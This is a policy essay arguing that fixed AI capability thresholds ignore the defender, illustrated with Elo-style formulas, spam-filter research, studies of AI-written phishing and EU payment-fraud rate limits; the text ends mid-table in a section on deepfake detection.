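# Why fixed capability thresholds can mislead where AI systems compete against each other

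## What a capability threshold measures and what an opponent changes

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which an AI developer or regulator requires extra safeguards for a model. The ability is usually dangerous, such as guiding a novice through making a known pathogen or breaking into a company's network without human help. Developers publish their thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, which specify the safeguards that each capability triggers. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to define the point at which severe risks from their models would become intolerable. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), the companies could state that point in terms of capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use a model. Most of the companies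 stated it in terms of capabilities.

In some fields, the danger also depends on the opponent. A spammer's success depends on the filter, a fraudster's on the bank's checks, and an intruder's on the network and the people watching it. These defences change from year to year and differ between targets, so the same test score can go with high risk in one place and low risk in another. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue that the same hacking capability can pose a manageable or an intolerable risk, depending on the available mitigations and the current threats. A fixed threshold can therefore become too strict or too lenient as the opponent changes.

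### Why developers test capability

An alternative is to limit risk itself, as aviation does. In the United States, the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that such limits are also more principled for AI than capability thresholds, because they refer directly to harm. But AI risk is hard to estimate. There are few past incidents, and the relevant information is divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence about who might attack. A company that must stay under a risk limit also has an incentive to produce a low estimate.

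Testers can check a system's capabilities before release, so Koessler and colleagues advise companies to decide how much risk is acceptable, set capability thresholds accordingly, and base their decisions mainly on those thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, takes a similar position in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). It presents capability thresholds as a workable compromise between limits on risk, which nobody can yet estimate well, and limits on training compute, which is easy to measure but only loosely connected to harm. The Forum also concedes that capability thresholds alone may miss how people use a system after deployment.

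Policies built on such a threshold usually take the form of if-then commitments. In Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), a developer promises to have mitigations Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay deployment if necessary. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two such levels. A model that reaches "High" in a tracked category needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them while it is still in development. A model counts as High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets".

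Developers then have to turn a sentence like that into a test. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes Google DeepMind's procedure. Staff work out how an attacker could cause severe harm with a model, write tasks that stand in for the abilities required, and map the threshold to a score on those tasks. If the model scores below it, the developer can argue that misuse is implausible and that no mitigations are necessary. Testers can rarely be sure they have found everything a model can do, so OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* allows the company to treat a threshold as crossed when it cannot rule that out. OpenAI has since found that it cannot rule out Critical cyber capability.

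All of this is reasonable, but the score describes the model, and a low score is not enough to show that the risk is low.

### Attempts, success and loss

For one kind of attack over one year, the expected harm is a product:

**expected loss = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × loss per success**

If there are a thousand attempts a year, each with a 20% chance of success, and each success causes a $50,000 loss, the expected loss is $10 million a year. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses this calculation to convert developers' differently worded thresholds into a common unit.

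Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, split the first factor again, into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes, and modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. The AI systems of the time raised the expected loss in seven of the nine, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase. The figures are uncertain because human experts estimated AI's effect for only one of the attacks, and language models simulating experts estimated it for the other eight. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The pattern still matters for thresholds because a model can increase harm by increasing the number of attempts, even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed.

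A capability test helps estimate the middle factor, but not the number of attackers or the value of what they take. Even the middle factor depends only partly on the attacker, a point that predates the AI debate. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)*, an information security standard, defines vulnerability as the probability that an attacker's capability exceeds the strength of the defences. (A companion document, The Open Group's *O-RA Standard*, dates the taxonomy's first edition to January 2009.) The taxonomy also defines a defence's strength relative to attackers, as the percentage of them it can be expected to resist. A password that resists 80% of attackers today will resist fewer once better cracking tools spread, even if the password stays the same.

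The taxonomy allows two ways to estimate the middle factor. An analyst can count how many attempts end in a loss, or can estimate the strength of both sides and work out how often the attacker will be stronger. A capability test provides only one of the two strength estimates that the second method needs.

Anterola and colleagues take their success probabilities from a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which evaluators test attackers or defenders. A full attack on this range takes 32 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten, so the calculation uses probabilities of about 0.2 and 0.6. These are fixed measures, meaning scores on tasks or against opponents that do not change between tests. They are good for comparing models, but they give the chances of success only on that network. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge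 that the range does not directly estimate how often real crime succeeds.

Murray and colleagues' own arithmetic shows how much one defence can matter. An attack in stages succeeds only if every stage does, so the chances multiply. If each of six stages has a 90% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds 53% of the time. If the defender strengthens one stage so that attackers get past it only 30% of the time, the overall figure falls to 18%, even though the attacker is as capable as before. Murray and colleagues leave most such reactions out of their models because attackers, they argue, probably adopt new tools faster than defenders do. That may be right for now, but it is an assumption about the opponent that no test of the AI model could confirm.

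### A contest in one formula

The simplest way to bring the defender back in is to give each side a rating, as Arpad Elo did for chess players. If A is the attacker's rating and D the defender's, the attacker's chance of success is

**P = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − A)/400))**

P depends only on the gap between the ratings. Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one. If both sides gain 200 points, P does not change, even though a fixed test of the attacker would show a large improvement.

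Suppose a developer sets its threshold at A = 1500. (Estimating such ratings from real matches is a problem of its own; the numbers here are only for illustration.)

| | Defender at 1100 | Defender at 1500 | Defender at 1700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker at 1400, below the threshold | 85% | 36% | 15% |
| Attacker at 1500, at the threshold | 91% | 50% | 24% |

The attacker at 1500 crosses the threshold and triggers the safeguards, but this is a false alarm if it faces a defender at 1700, against which it succeeds only 24% of the time. The attacker at 1400 triggers nothing, yet it succeeds 85% of the time against a defender at 1100, so staying under the threshold gives false comfort.

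Koessler and colleagues observe that companies tend to ask whether a capability could possibly cause large-scale harm and neglect how likely that is, which can make thresholds too strict, and so cause false alarms, if society builds up its defences. False comfort seems the worse error, and uneven defences can cause it even if they don't weaken. A developer may set its threshold with well-protected companies in mind while criminals attack small firms such as dentists' offices. In the ransomware models of Murray and colleagues, better AI greatly increased the number of successful attacks on small firms and only modestly increased those on large ones.

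Whether 24% deserves the name of false alarm depends on the other two factors. An attacker who can try ten times, with the same independent chance each time, gets in at least once with a probability of 94%. For a bank transfer that might be intolerable; for a spam message it hardly matters. The formula can take this into account if the developer first says what chance of success per attempt, p, it is willing to accept. The threshold that keeps to that tolerance is

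**A\* = D + 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))**

For p = 24% the second term is about −200, so the threshold should be 200 points below the defender. That puts it at 1500 for a defender at 1700 and at 900 for a defender at 1100. If a developer keeps its threshold at 1500 when D changes, it unintentionally changes how much risk it tolerates.

So a developer can reduce the risk without changing the model. Shah and colleagues list hardening society's defences among their mitigations, for instance by using AI to patch critical infrastructure quickly. If that works, D goes up and P comes down, but the model's score on the dangerous-capability tasks stays the same.

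A single rating for each side is a crude picture. The Open Group compares defences to a rope, whose tensile strength matters if someone hangs a weight on it but is irrelevant if someone sets it on fire. Antivirus software doesn't stop an employee who defrauds the payment system from inside. An opponent-relative measure is a score that depends on the system the model faces. Testers who report one therefore have to state the kind of attack and the reference opponent, which is the particular attacker or defender they tested the model against. Without both, the score is hardly more informative than a general claim that the model is capable.

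### Relative to whom

In AI policy, a developer may compare its model with the defences the model will meet or with what a rival developer has already released. The two comparisons are easy to mix up, but only the defences are the opponent in the contest. The rival's model matters because it affects what an attacker could do anyway, and therefore marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds compared with a stated baseline.

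In the formula, the defender supplies D and the rival supplies an alternative value of A. Suppose the defender is at 1100, a rival has already released a model at 1490, and a new model reaches 1500. The new model raises the attacker's chance of winning by only half a percentage point, so its marginal risk is close to zero, but the defender still loses nine contests out of ten. A developer that reports only the marginal risk omits the loss rate, which is what the defender cares about.

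Small steps also add up. If developers overtake one another by ten points at a time, starting from 1100, while the defender stays at 1100, no single release adds more than about one and a half percentage points to the attacker's chance of success. Forty releases raise it from 50% to 91%. Jackson and colleagues object to comparisons with earlier AI systems because each new increase looks acceptable next to the last one, and people gradually come to treat an intolerable risk as normal. Koessler and colleagues still prefer marginal to total risk where AI worsens an existing danger such as cybercrime, but they point out that nobody has settled the baseline. It could be a world without current AI systems or a world with them, and in the second case it could include the company's own earlier models or only its competitors'. Several developers' frameworks contain clauses about rivals that rest on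 this second meaning of "relative".

### The date inside the comparison

Calling capability thresholds "fixed" simplifies somewhat, since many already contain a comparison. For each one, it helps to ask what date or state of the world the comparison refers to. The examples below come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the survey of developers' thresholds by Jackson and colleagues, and, for Google's baseline, Anterola and colleagues.

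| Threshold | What the developer compares with | Where that leaves the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 | Fixed by date |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement, High | Its own researchers' 2024 baseline | Fixed by date |
| Google DeepMind, cyber (September 2025) | A world without generative AI | Hypothetical, and harder to observe each year |
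| Amazon, cyber | Other publicly available research or tools | Moves as others publish |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | "Reasonably hardened targets" | Undated |
| Meta, zero-day flaws | Defenders' ability to find and patch the flaws first | Moves with the defenders |

The first four rows measure uplift, the difference between what people can do with the model and what they could do without it. Those people are OpenAI's own researchers in the self-improvement row and would-be attackers in the other three, where the comparison leaves out the defender. A model that raises an attacker from 1300 to 1500 adds 28 percentage points to the chance of success against a defender at 1400, but only 2 points against a defender at 2100. A dated baseline such as 2021 cannot drift upward as AI tools spread, so it avoids the creeping normalisation that worries Jackson and colleagues, but it also doesn't reflect changes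 in the defences.

OpenAI's cyber threshold mentions the defender but gives no date. "Reasonably hardened" could mean hardened by the standards of April 2025, when OpenAI published the wording, or by the standards at the time of the test. If the April 2025 standards apply, the threshold stays fixed, and a model may cross it by defeating defences that most targets have since replaced. If the standards at the time of the test apply, the threshold rises as ordinary defences improve, and someone has to find out what those defences are. The framework justifies the threshold by the danger of upsetting the "current" balance between cyber offence and defence, and "current" is ambiguous in the same way. The later *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats the phrase about hardened targets, again without a date.

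Meta's threshold comes closest to describing a contest. It applies when a model can find critical zero-days (software flaws unknown to those who could fix them) in popular software and reliably exploit them "before defenders can find and patch them". Read literally, this describes a race, and faster defenders would make the threshold harder to reach. However, the ability Meta lists as the sign that a model has reached it is reliably finding and exploiting flaws in complex, real-world code, which a tester can measure without a defender.

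## Spam filters and spammers

Spammers and the people who filter their mail have been adapting to each other for decades. Early filters used rules, such as blocking any message that contained certain keywords, and spammers got past them by changing the words. Statistical filters were harder to evade. The standard kind, naive Bayes, learns from sorted mail how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate messages, then uses all the words in a new message to estimate whether it is spam. Spammers responded by adding words common in legitimate mail and breaking up words typical of spam with punctuation, as Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues describe in *Adversarial Classification* (2004).

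Defenders also began to check the sender. Mail servers refused messages from internet addresses on shared blacklists, so spammers moved to botnets, networks of hijacked computers whose addresses were not yet listed. According to *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008), those blacklists led to the rise of large botnets, and content filters pushed spammers into writing software that words every message differently. Authentication standards such as SPF and DKIM now help a receiving server check whether a message really comes from the domain it names. This makes it harder to pose as a bank's own domain, but anyone can still register a similar one.

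Google's filters let through only one spam message in a thousand, according to *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025), but that rate applies to the spam people were sending at the time.

### A filter that expects disguise

Dalvi and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game between filter and spammer, with costs on both sides. They dropped the assumption, which most machine learning makes, that the data don't change in response to the model.

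The filter moves first. It gives each word a weight:

**weight = log (frequency in spam / frequency in legitimate mail)**

The filter then adds up the weights in a message and blocks the message if the total is above a cut-off. The cut-off depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Losing a real email is much worse than seeing some spam, so Dalvi and colleagues counted it as 10, 100 or 1,000 times as bad.

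The spammer then looks for the smallest changes that bring the total below the cut-off. In the experiments, the spammer gained 20 units for getting a message through and lost one for each added word. Suppose a message is 6 points over the cut-off and each innocent word takes off half a point. Twelve words are enough, so the spammer adds them, losing 12 units to gain 20. If the message were 11 points over, it would need 22 words, and the spammer would lose more than it gained.

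In the last move, the filter's designer, who knows these costs, works out what the spammer will do. For an incoming message x′, the adapted filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam that the spammer would have sent in that form:

**P(x′ | spam, after disguise) = sum of P(x | spam) over every x the spammer would turn into x′**

A message that falls just below the cut-off because of a few innocent words now looks suspicious, since disguised spam looks the same.

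Dalvi and colleagues tested this on mail from a linguistics mailing list, with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam. These are the numbers of spam messages that got through at the lowest penalty for blocking real mail:

| Spammer's tactic | Ordinary filter | Adapted filter |
|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 94 | not tested |
| Adding up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Swapping up to 20 words for synonyms | 408 | 164 |

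The ordinary filter catches 80% of undisguised spam but none once spammers add words, and a fixed test on undisguised spam would not reveal this failure. The spammer's score also depends on the filter. Adding twenty well-chosen words gets spam past the ordinary filter every time and past the other filter 19% of the time.

These results assume that both sides know everything about each other. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) called it unrealistic to assume that the attacker knows the filter perfectly, and instead studied how an attacker might reverse-engineer it. According to the news site 150sec, spammers at the time were largely guessing because they couldn't reliably tell which emails had arrived. So 481 is close to the best a spammer could hope for, and 93 depends on the designer guessing the spammer's costs correctly.

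Dalvi and colleagues also ran the word-adding game for many rounds, and the filter's performance kept swinging between two levels. Once spammers had used their favourite innocent words, those words became evidence of spam, so the spammers dropped them and the words became innocent again. A test in any one round would have measured only one of the two levels.

### What a million messages earn

In that game, spammers give up when a disguise costs more than delivery is worth. Kanich and colleagues measured what delivery was worth in practice by infiltrating a botnet called Storm. Storm's operators sent instructions to the hijacked computers through go-between machines. The researchers ran eight of these and changed the links in the spam instructions that passed through, so that anyone who clicked landed on a harmless copy of the spammers' site. Storm would have sent the same spam without the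 researchers' involvement. Their copy of an online pharmacy showed an error at the checkout, so a "sale" here means an attempt to buy.

Over 26 days in spring 2008, Storm's machines sent 347.6 million of these pharmacy emails, and mail servers accepted about 82.7 million. The emails produced 10,522 visits and 28 sales, or one sale for every 12.4 million emails sent. The sales totaled $2,731.88.

Sales came to just under $8 per million emails, and the pharmacy probably kept about half. Spammers for hire reportedly charged a little under $80 per million, so anyone paying that price would have lost heavily. Kanich and colleagues estimate that sending would have had to be twenty times cheaper for the campaign to make a profit. They suspect that Storm's operators ran the pharmacy campaign themselves, at little cost beyond the wages of a few programmers. They also warn against generalising from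 one campaign, and this one produced only 28 sales.

The reasoning holds up better than the exact figures:

**profit per message = chance of a sale × spammer's share of the price − cost of sending**

Better text can only raise the chance of a sale. If the pharmacy's emails had been twice as persuasive, the spammer's share would have risen from about $4 to about $8 per million emails, still far below $80. If the cost of sending falls below $4, the same clumsy text makes money, and it then pays to send as much as possible. Kanich and colleagues note that content filters made spammers send even more. A better filter can therefore increase spam without increasing harm, so the volume of spam is a poor measure of harm.

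A more useful figure is the cost per successful message:

**cost per success = cost per message / chance that a message succeeds**

At retail prices, the pharmacy campaign would have cost about $990 for each sale of about $98. Cost per sale is an opponent-relative measure, because better filters lower the chance of success and blacklists raise the cost of sending. In 2008, half of the machines that one major blacklist added after they had received spamming orders were listed within an hour and a half of receiving them.

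### Mail written by language models

*AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (Schneier on Security, 2024) explains that before language models, phishers had to choose between mass emails, which were cheap to send but ineffective, and personal ones, which worked well but took a lot of time. A language model can write the personal kind for a few cents.

Criminals now use AI to write malicious email. Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with the email security company Barracuda to measure how much. They assumed that people had written nearly all email sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and used that email to check how often their detectors raised false alarms. According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), by April 2025 AI was writing 51% of spam but only 14% of business email compromise,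 in which a fraudster typically asks a senior employee for a payment. The AI-written emails were more formal than the human-written ones and had fewer mistakes, but were no more urgent. Attackers also seemed to be generating different wordings to see which got past the filters.

Other estimates are much higher. KnowBe4, which sells security training, says that 82% of phishing emails involve AI, and *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on AI-written phishing, repeats the figure. The two companies count different kinds of mail, and both sell protection against it.

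*The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) reports that older filters that rely on keywords, sender reputation and similar fixed features do much worse once a language model has rephrased the message. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) tested a university's commercial filter on 3,949 of their phishing emails, and it flagged one.

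But language models also make good filters. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 363 phishing emails, most of them AI-written, and it caught 97%. It raised no false alarms, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails. A filter that wrongly blocked one legitimate email in ten, too many for practical use, would still have a 15% chance of raising no false alarms on 18. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* found that newer models were also good at spotting phishing but had trouble telling ordinary spam from legitimate mail.

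Three trials tested how people respond. All of them counted clicks on a link in the email.

| Trial | Ordinary phishing | Written by AI | Written by specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails* (112 people) | 19–28% | 30–44% | 69–79% |
| Heiding and colleagues (101 people) | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues (7,741 people) | 4% | 10% | 24% |

The first row comes from *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024). In the second trial, the AI wrote each person an individual email, while the expert wrote a single email for the whole group, so the first two rows don't establish that AI went from below expert level to expert level within a year. In the third trial, both the AI and the specialist wrote individual emails from the same public information, and the specialist did more than twice as well. Czybik and colleagues used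 small models on their own computers and had to warn staff that a phishing exercise was coming, so a criminal with a better model would probably do better than 10%.

More personal detail doesn't always help the attacker. In Czybik and colleagues' trial, the people with the most public information about them clicked least, apparently because the model paraphrased long profiles vaguely. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, showed 180 American workers AI-written phishing emails with increasing amounts of detail about their jobs. With each additional level of detail, the odds that workers said they would click rose by 28%, but details that were wrong or out of place made them suspicious. The workers were answering a survey and knew the emails were fake.

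### Cheap emails and good emails

Heiding and colleagues calculate that AI can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable by saving time, even though their AI emails were no more persuasive than a human expert's. Their figures imply that if the attacker earns a Russian wage of $5.47 an hour and 2.35% of clicks lead to a payout, each successful phish costs about $215 with a human expert and $11 with AI. The payout is $136, so AI turns a loss into a profit.

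However, the $215 estimate of the expert's cost is too high for some attacks. It assumes half an hour of work for each email sent, but in the trial the same email went to about 25 people. Dividing the half-hour among them lowers the cost to about $9. The AI is better value only when the targets are too varied to share an email. The payout rate is also a guess, which Heiding and colleagues took from legitimate online marketing.

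Czybik and colleagues' trial allows a fairer comparison, because their specialist spent seven minutes on each email. At the same Russian wage, the specialist's emails cost about $2.60 per click, while the AI's, at three cents each, cost 30 cents per click. The AI was almost nine times cheaper per click, but a test of how convincing the emails were would have ranked it below the specialist.

Delivery also costs money, because filters block domains that send too much mail and attackers have to buy new ones. Heiding and colleagues allow one cent per email for this. With this included, a click costs about 40 cents with personalised AI emails and about 26 cents with generic ones, which cost almost nothing to write. Personalising becomes cheaper only when delivery costs more than about two cents per email, or when the attacker has few targets and can't send more emails. These rough estimates combine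 figures from different studies, but they suggest that better filtering could itself push attackers towards personalised phishing.

### The filter learns faster than the reader

A phishing email has to get past two opponents that change at very different speeds. The filter's operator can update it within hours of the first reports. When Heiding and colleagues tried to use real spam from their own inboxes as a comparison, many email programs blocked it, often because people had already reported its text or links, so they had to tone it down until it got through. AI weakens this defence by making every message different. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* reports that this has reduced the value of blocklists. Filters that classify messages by their purpose may restore some of the lost protection.

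People learn much more slowly. At the university where Czybik and colleagues worked, 5.3% of staff clicked in one awareness exercise in 2024 and 7.0% in another. In the new trial, 4.1% clicked on a very similar email. Training may explain the drop, but holidays and abandoned accounts may too.

A fixed test of persuasion stays useful for longer than a fixed test of evasion. If a model's emails fool 10% of a particular group of readers this year, they will probably fool a similar share next year, but the model's success against this year's spam filter may not last a month. Testers still have to say who the readers were, because the click rate for ordinary phishing emails was 4% in one trial and up to 28% in another.

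### Would a phishing threshold have helped?

Suppose a developer had decided in 2023 that a model needs extra safeguards once it "writes convincing phishing". Models had met that threshold by late 2024, according to Heiding and colleagues' evidence. A few months later, AI was writing half of spam, so the threshold would have predicted adoption reasonably well.

A matching change in harm is harder to find. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, counted 932,923 phishing attacks in the third quarter of 2024, according to *ALHD* (2025), and 1,003,924 in the first quarter of 2025, according to Francia and colleagues. The two counts don't show whether AI contributed to the 8% rise. Asaf Cidon, one of the Columbia researchers, told TechRepublic that nobody should be concerned about AI-generated spam for now, as long as it stays text-based. His statement therefore doesn't cover deepfake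 impersonation.

The threshold therefore looks like a false alarm for bulk spam. Spam was already cheap to write, so better writing removed no important obstacle. Targeted phishing is different because the writer's time was the main expense. According to Barracuda figures cited by Czybik and colleagues, targeted emails make up 0.1% of phishing but are linked to 66% of data breaches, so a serious increase could be invisible in the total count. The threshold treats both kinds of mail alike. A developer would have learned more from the cost per successful message against current filters, measured separately for bulk and targeted mail.

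In most of these trials, even that figure would measure success only up to the click. A stolen password is of little use if the account also requires a second form of identification, and a bank can still block a fraudulent payment.

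## Payment fraud and Europe's fraud-rate limits

A fraudster who has tricked someone into revealing a card number or password still has to get the money out. In Europe, the main obstacle is strong customer authentication, which requires payers to prove who they are with at least two of three things: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a face or fingerprint). For online payments, the check also produces a one-time code that works only for that amount and payee, so a thief who intercepts it can't use it to send the money elsewhere.

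Extra checks also make paying slower, so EU law lets banks skip them for some payments. Under one exemption in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), a bank or other payment provider may skip authentication for payments that look low-risk, as long as its measured fraud rate doesn't exceed a limit. A fraud rate is an outcome rate, meaning the harm that gets through per unit of activity. It reflects how well banks are doing against fraudsters, so applying the limit doesn't require an estimate of how capable the fraudsters are.

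### The limits

The exemption, called transaction risk analysis, covers payments made remotely, usually online. The provider has to analyse each payment in real time and find none of the listed warning signs, which include unusual spending, malware and a suspicious location. Its fraud rate must also be within the limit for a payment of that size:

| Payment of up to | Limit for cards | Limit for credit transfers |
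|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The fraud-rate limits for this exemption tighten as payments grow. To exempt payments of up to €500 instead of €100, a provider needs a fraud rate thirteen times lower for cards and three times lower for credit transfers, which are payments from one bank account to another. No provider may use the exemption for payments above €500.

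Providers calculate the rate over a rolling period of 90 days, separately for cards and credit transfers:

**fraud rate = value of fraudulent remote payments / value of all remote payments of that type**

Stolen money counts toward the fraud rate even if the bank later recovers it, and no matter who bears the loss, so a provider can't lower its rate by passing losses on to customers. The denominator includes fully authenticated payments as well as exempted ones.

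A provider that exceeds a limit must immediately tell its national regulator and explain how it will get back under. If it stays over for two consecutive quarters, it must stop using the exemption for payments in that range. It can start again once its rate has been at or below the limit for one quarter and it has notified the regulator and provided evidence of this. Auditors check the method and the reported rates every year, and an external auditor must do this in the first year and at least every three years after that.

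The European Banking Authority (EBA) has confirmed that only the provider using the exemption has to meet the limit, regardless of the fraud rates of the other providers involved in the payment. It also allowed no grace period, so providers that wanted the exemption had to be under the limit on 14 September 2019, the day the rules began to apply.

### One provider's year

Suppose a provider handles €2 billion of remote card payments every quarter and wants to exempt payments of up to €250, for which the limit is 0.06%.

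| Quarter | Fraud | Fraud rate | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €1.0 million | 0.050% | The provider can use the exemption |
| 2 | €1.3 million | 0.065% | It reports the breach but can continue |
| 3 | €1.4 million | 0.070% | It has to stop |
| 4 | €1.1 million | 0.055% | It can resume after giving notice and evidence |

The provider can exempt payments of up to €100 all year, because its rate stays well below 0.13%.

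The first quarter's €1 million could come from 20,000 attempts, each with a 25% chance of success and an average loss of €200 if it succeeds. If AI helps fraudsters double their attempts and the provider's defences stay the same, fraud rises to €2 million and the rate to 0.1%. If the provider's monitoring also improves enough to halve the chance of success, the rate stays at 0.05%. A test of the fraudsters' AI would give the same score in both cases, but the provider would eventually lose the exemption only in the first.

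The limit sets how much fraud the EU will accept, so it doesn't have to change whenever one side improves. The EBA was supposed to review the limits by March 2021, but the September 2023 version of the regulation still had the original ones. A capability threshold that old would probably have been obsolete. The limits may still be too lenient. The European Commission wrote in the preamble that it expected the new data on fraud rates to help the EBA propose limits that would make remote payments safer.

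The rate covers all of a provider's remote payments of one type, so it can be low even when some of those payments are much riskier than the rest. In the first quarter of the example, the provider might have exempted €200 million of payments, with a fraud rate of 0.14%, and authenticated the other €1.8 billion, with a rate of 0.04%. The exempted payments' rate is above even the loosest limit, but the overall rate is 0.05%, so the provider can keep exempting payments of up to €250.

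Official statistics show a milder pattern. According to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) by the EBA and the European Central Bank (ECB), remote card payments exempted through transaction risk analysis had a fraud rate of about 0.08% in the second half of 2024. The rate for all remote card payments in 2024 was 0.091%. A provider with that average rate could exempt card payments only up to €100.

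New EU payment laws will keep this approach but may change the numbers. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, adopted them by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). The lawyers Zammit and Savona write that the agreed text keeps strong authentication and clarifies the exemptions, including transaction risk analysis. New technical standards, due twelve months after the regulation enters into force, will set the detailed criteria (Sartor and Orban, *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, 2026). According to *Ue*, a report by the Italian news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, the regulation's rules will apply 18 to 21 months after publication, which means late spring 2028 at the earliest.

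### Where the fraud went

The EBA and ECB put payment fraud in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) at €4.2 billion in 2024, 17% more than in 2023. Credit transfers accounted for €2.5 billion, up 24%, and cards for €1.3 billion, up 4%. In Ireland, fraudulent payments rose by 27% to €179 million in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Calls for Payment Safeguards as Fraud Losses Rise* (2026). Austria's central bank, the OeNB (2026), reported €115.4 million in fraudulent payments for 2025 and a provisional €50.8 million for the first half of 2026.

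Authentication seems to work well for cards. Within the EEA, card payments without it had twice the fraud rate of those with it in 2024. The ratio was three to one when the shop's payment provider was outside the EEA, where authentication may not be compulsory. For credit transfers, however, authenticated payments have the higher fraud rate. The EBA and ECB explain that banks tend to exempt the safest transfers, such as those between a customer's own accounts, and authenticate the ones that attract fraudsters. Card payments with and without authentication also differ in other ways, so the gap in their fraud rates doesn't show exactly how much authentication helps.

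Fraudsters have concentrated where checks are weaker. Chip cards made counterfeiting harder, and 83% of card fraud by value now happens remotely, although remote payments make up only 28% of card spending. Card payments to providers outside the EEA, where European authentication rules may not apply, also had a fraud rate 17 times that of domestic ones.

The biggest change is in credit transfers, where fraudsters increasingly persuade the customer to make the payment. For example, they may pose as the bank and warn the customer that their savings are in danger. This kind of deception accounted for 57% of credit-transfer fraud by value in the first half of 2022 and 76% in the second half of 2024. Authentication offers little protection because the real customer passes the check. The EBA (2025) concluded that strong authentication still works against the kinds of fraud it was meant to prevent,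 but that stopping fraudsters from manipulating payers will require new defences.

Displacement, in which securing one channel pushes fraud into another, seems to explain only part of this. The EBA and ECB's totals and percentages imply that fraud through manipulated customers rose from about €1.3 billion in 2023 to €1.9 billion in 2024, while all other credit-transfer fraud fell from about €0.71 billion to €0.65 billion. The fall is only about a tenth of the rise, so most of the increase can't be money that fraudsters had been stealing in other ways the year before. Some of it may be money they would have stolen in other ways if authentication hadn't stopped them, but the statistics can't show this.

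The shift matters for the fraud-rate limits because a provider that breaches one has to authenticate more payments. That is a sensible remedy for cards, since manipulated customers account for only about 9% of remote card fraud. For credit transfers, it would do little about three quarters of the fraud. (Providers rarely use the exemption for credit transfers anyway, though its use is growing.)

Banks also have less reason to prevent fraud that their customers pay for. Customers bore about 85% of the losses from credit-transfer fraud in 2024, compared with 38% for cards. According to the law firm Linklaters, the new EU rules will make providers liable when a fraudster initiates or changes a payment. They also include specific rules for fraudsters who impersonate the provider's staff, and the check that a payee's name matches the account will expand to cover all credit transfers.

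### Fake faces and voices

Deepfakes, which are images, audio or video generated or altered with AI, make impersonation easier. A fraudster can use a cloned voice to pose as a relative or a bank employee, or a fake face to open an account in someone else's name. The Commission's regulation requires devices that check faces, voices or fingerprints to have a "very low probability" of accepting the wrong person. It gives no figure for that probability and doesn't specify what kind of fake it applies to.

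Banks and others can use software to detect deepfakes, and developers usually test it on standard collections of real and fake media. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether the results carried over to fakes then in circulation. They gathered 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites, in 52 languages. Most of the material came from people who submitted suspected fakes to TrueMedia.org, a free detection service used at first by journalists and fact-checkers. They also collected posts from X that users had flagged as manipulated.

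A team of seven then labelled each item as real or fake by tracing original sources, consulting professional fact-checkers and looking for signs of manipulation, such as lips that didn't match the words. They left out anything they couldn't classify. When the team's leader relabelled a tenth of the material, the new labels differed from the originals less than 10% of the time, so Chandra and colleagues estimated that a good detector should be at least 90% accurate.

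They tested three freely available detectors for each medium. Each score below is an AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real item. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The first two columns average the three detectors' scores.

| | Older benchmarks | Fakes from 2024 | Best free detector after retraining | Best commercial detector |
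|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
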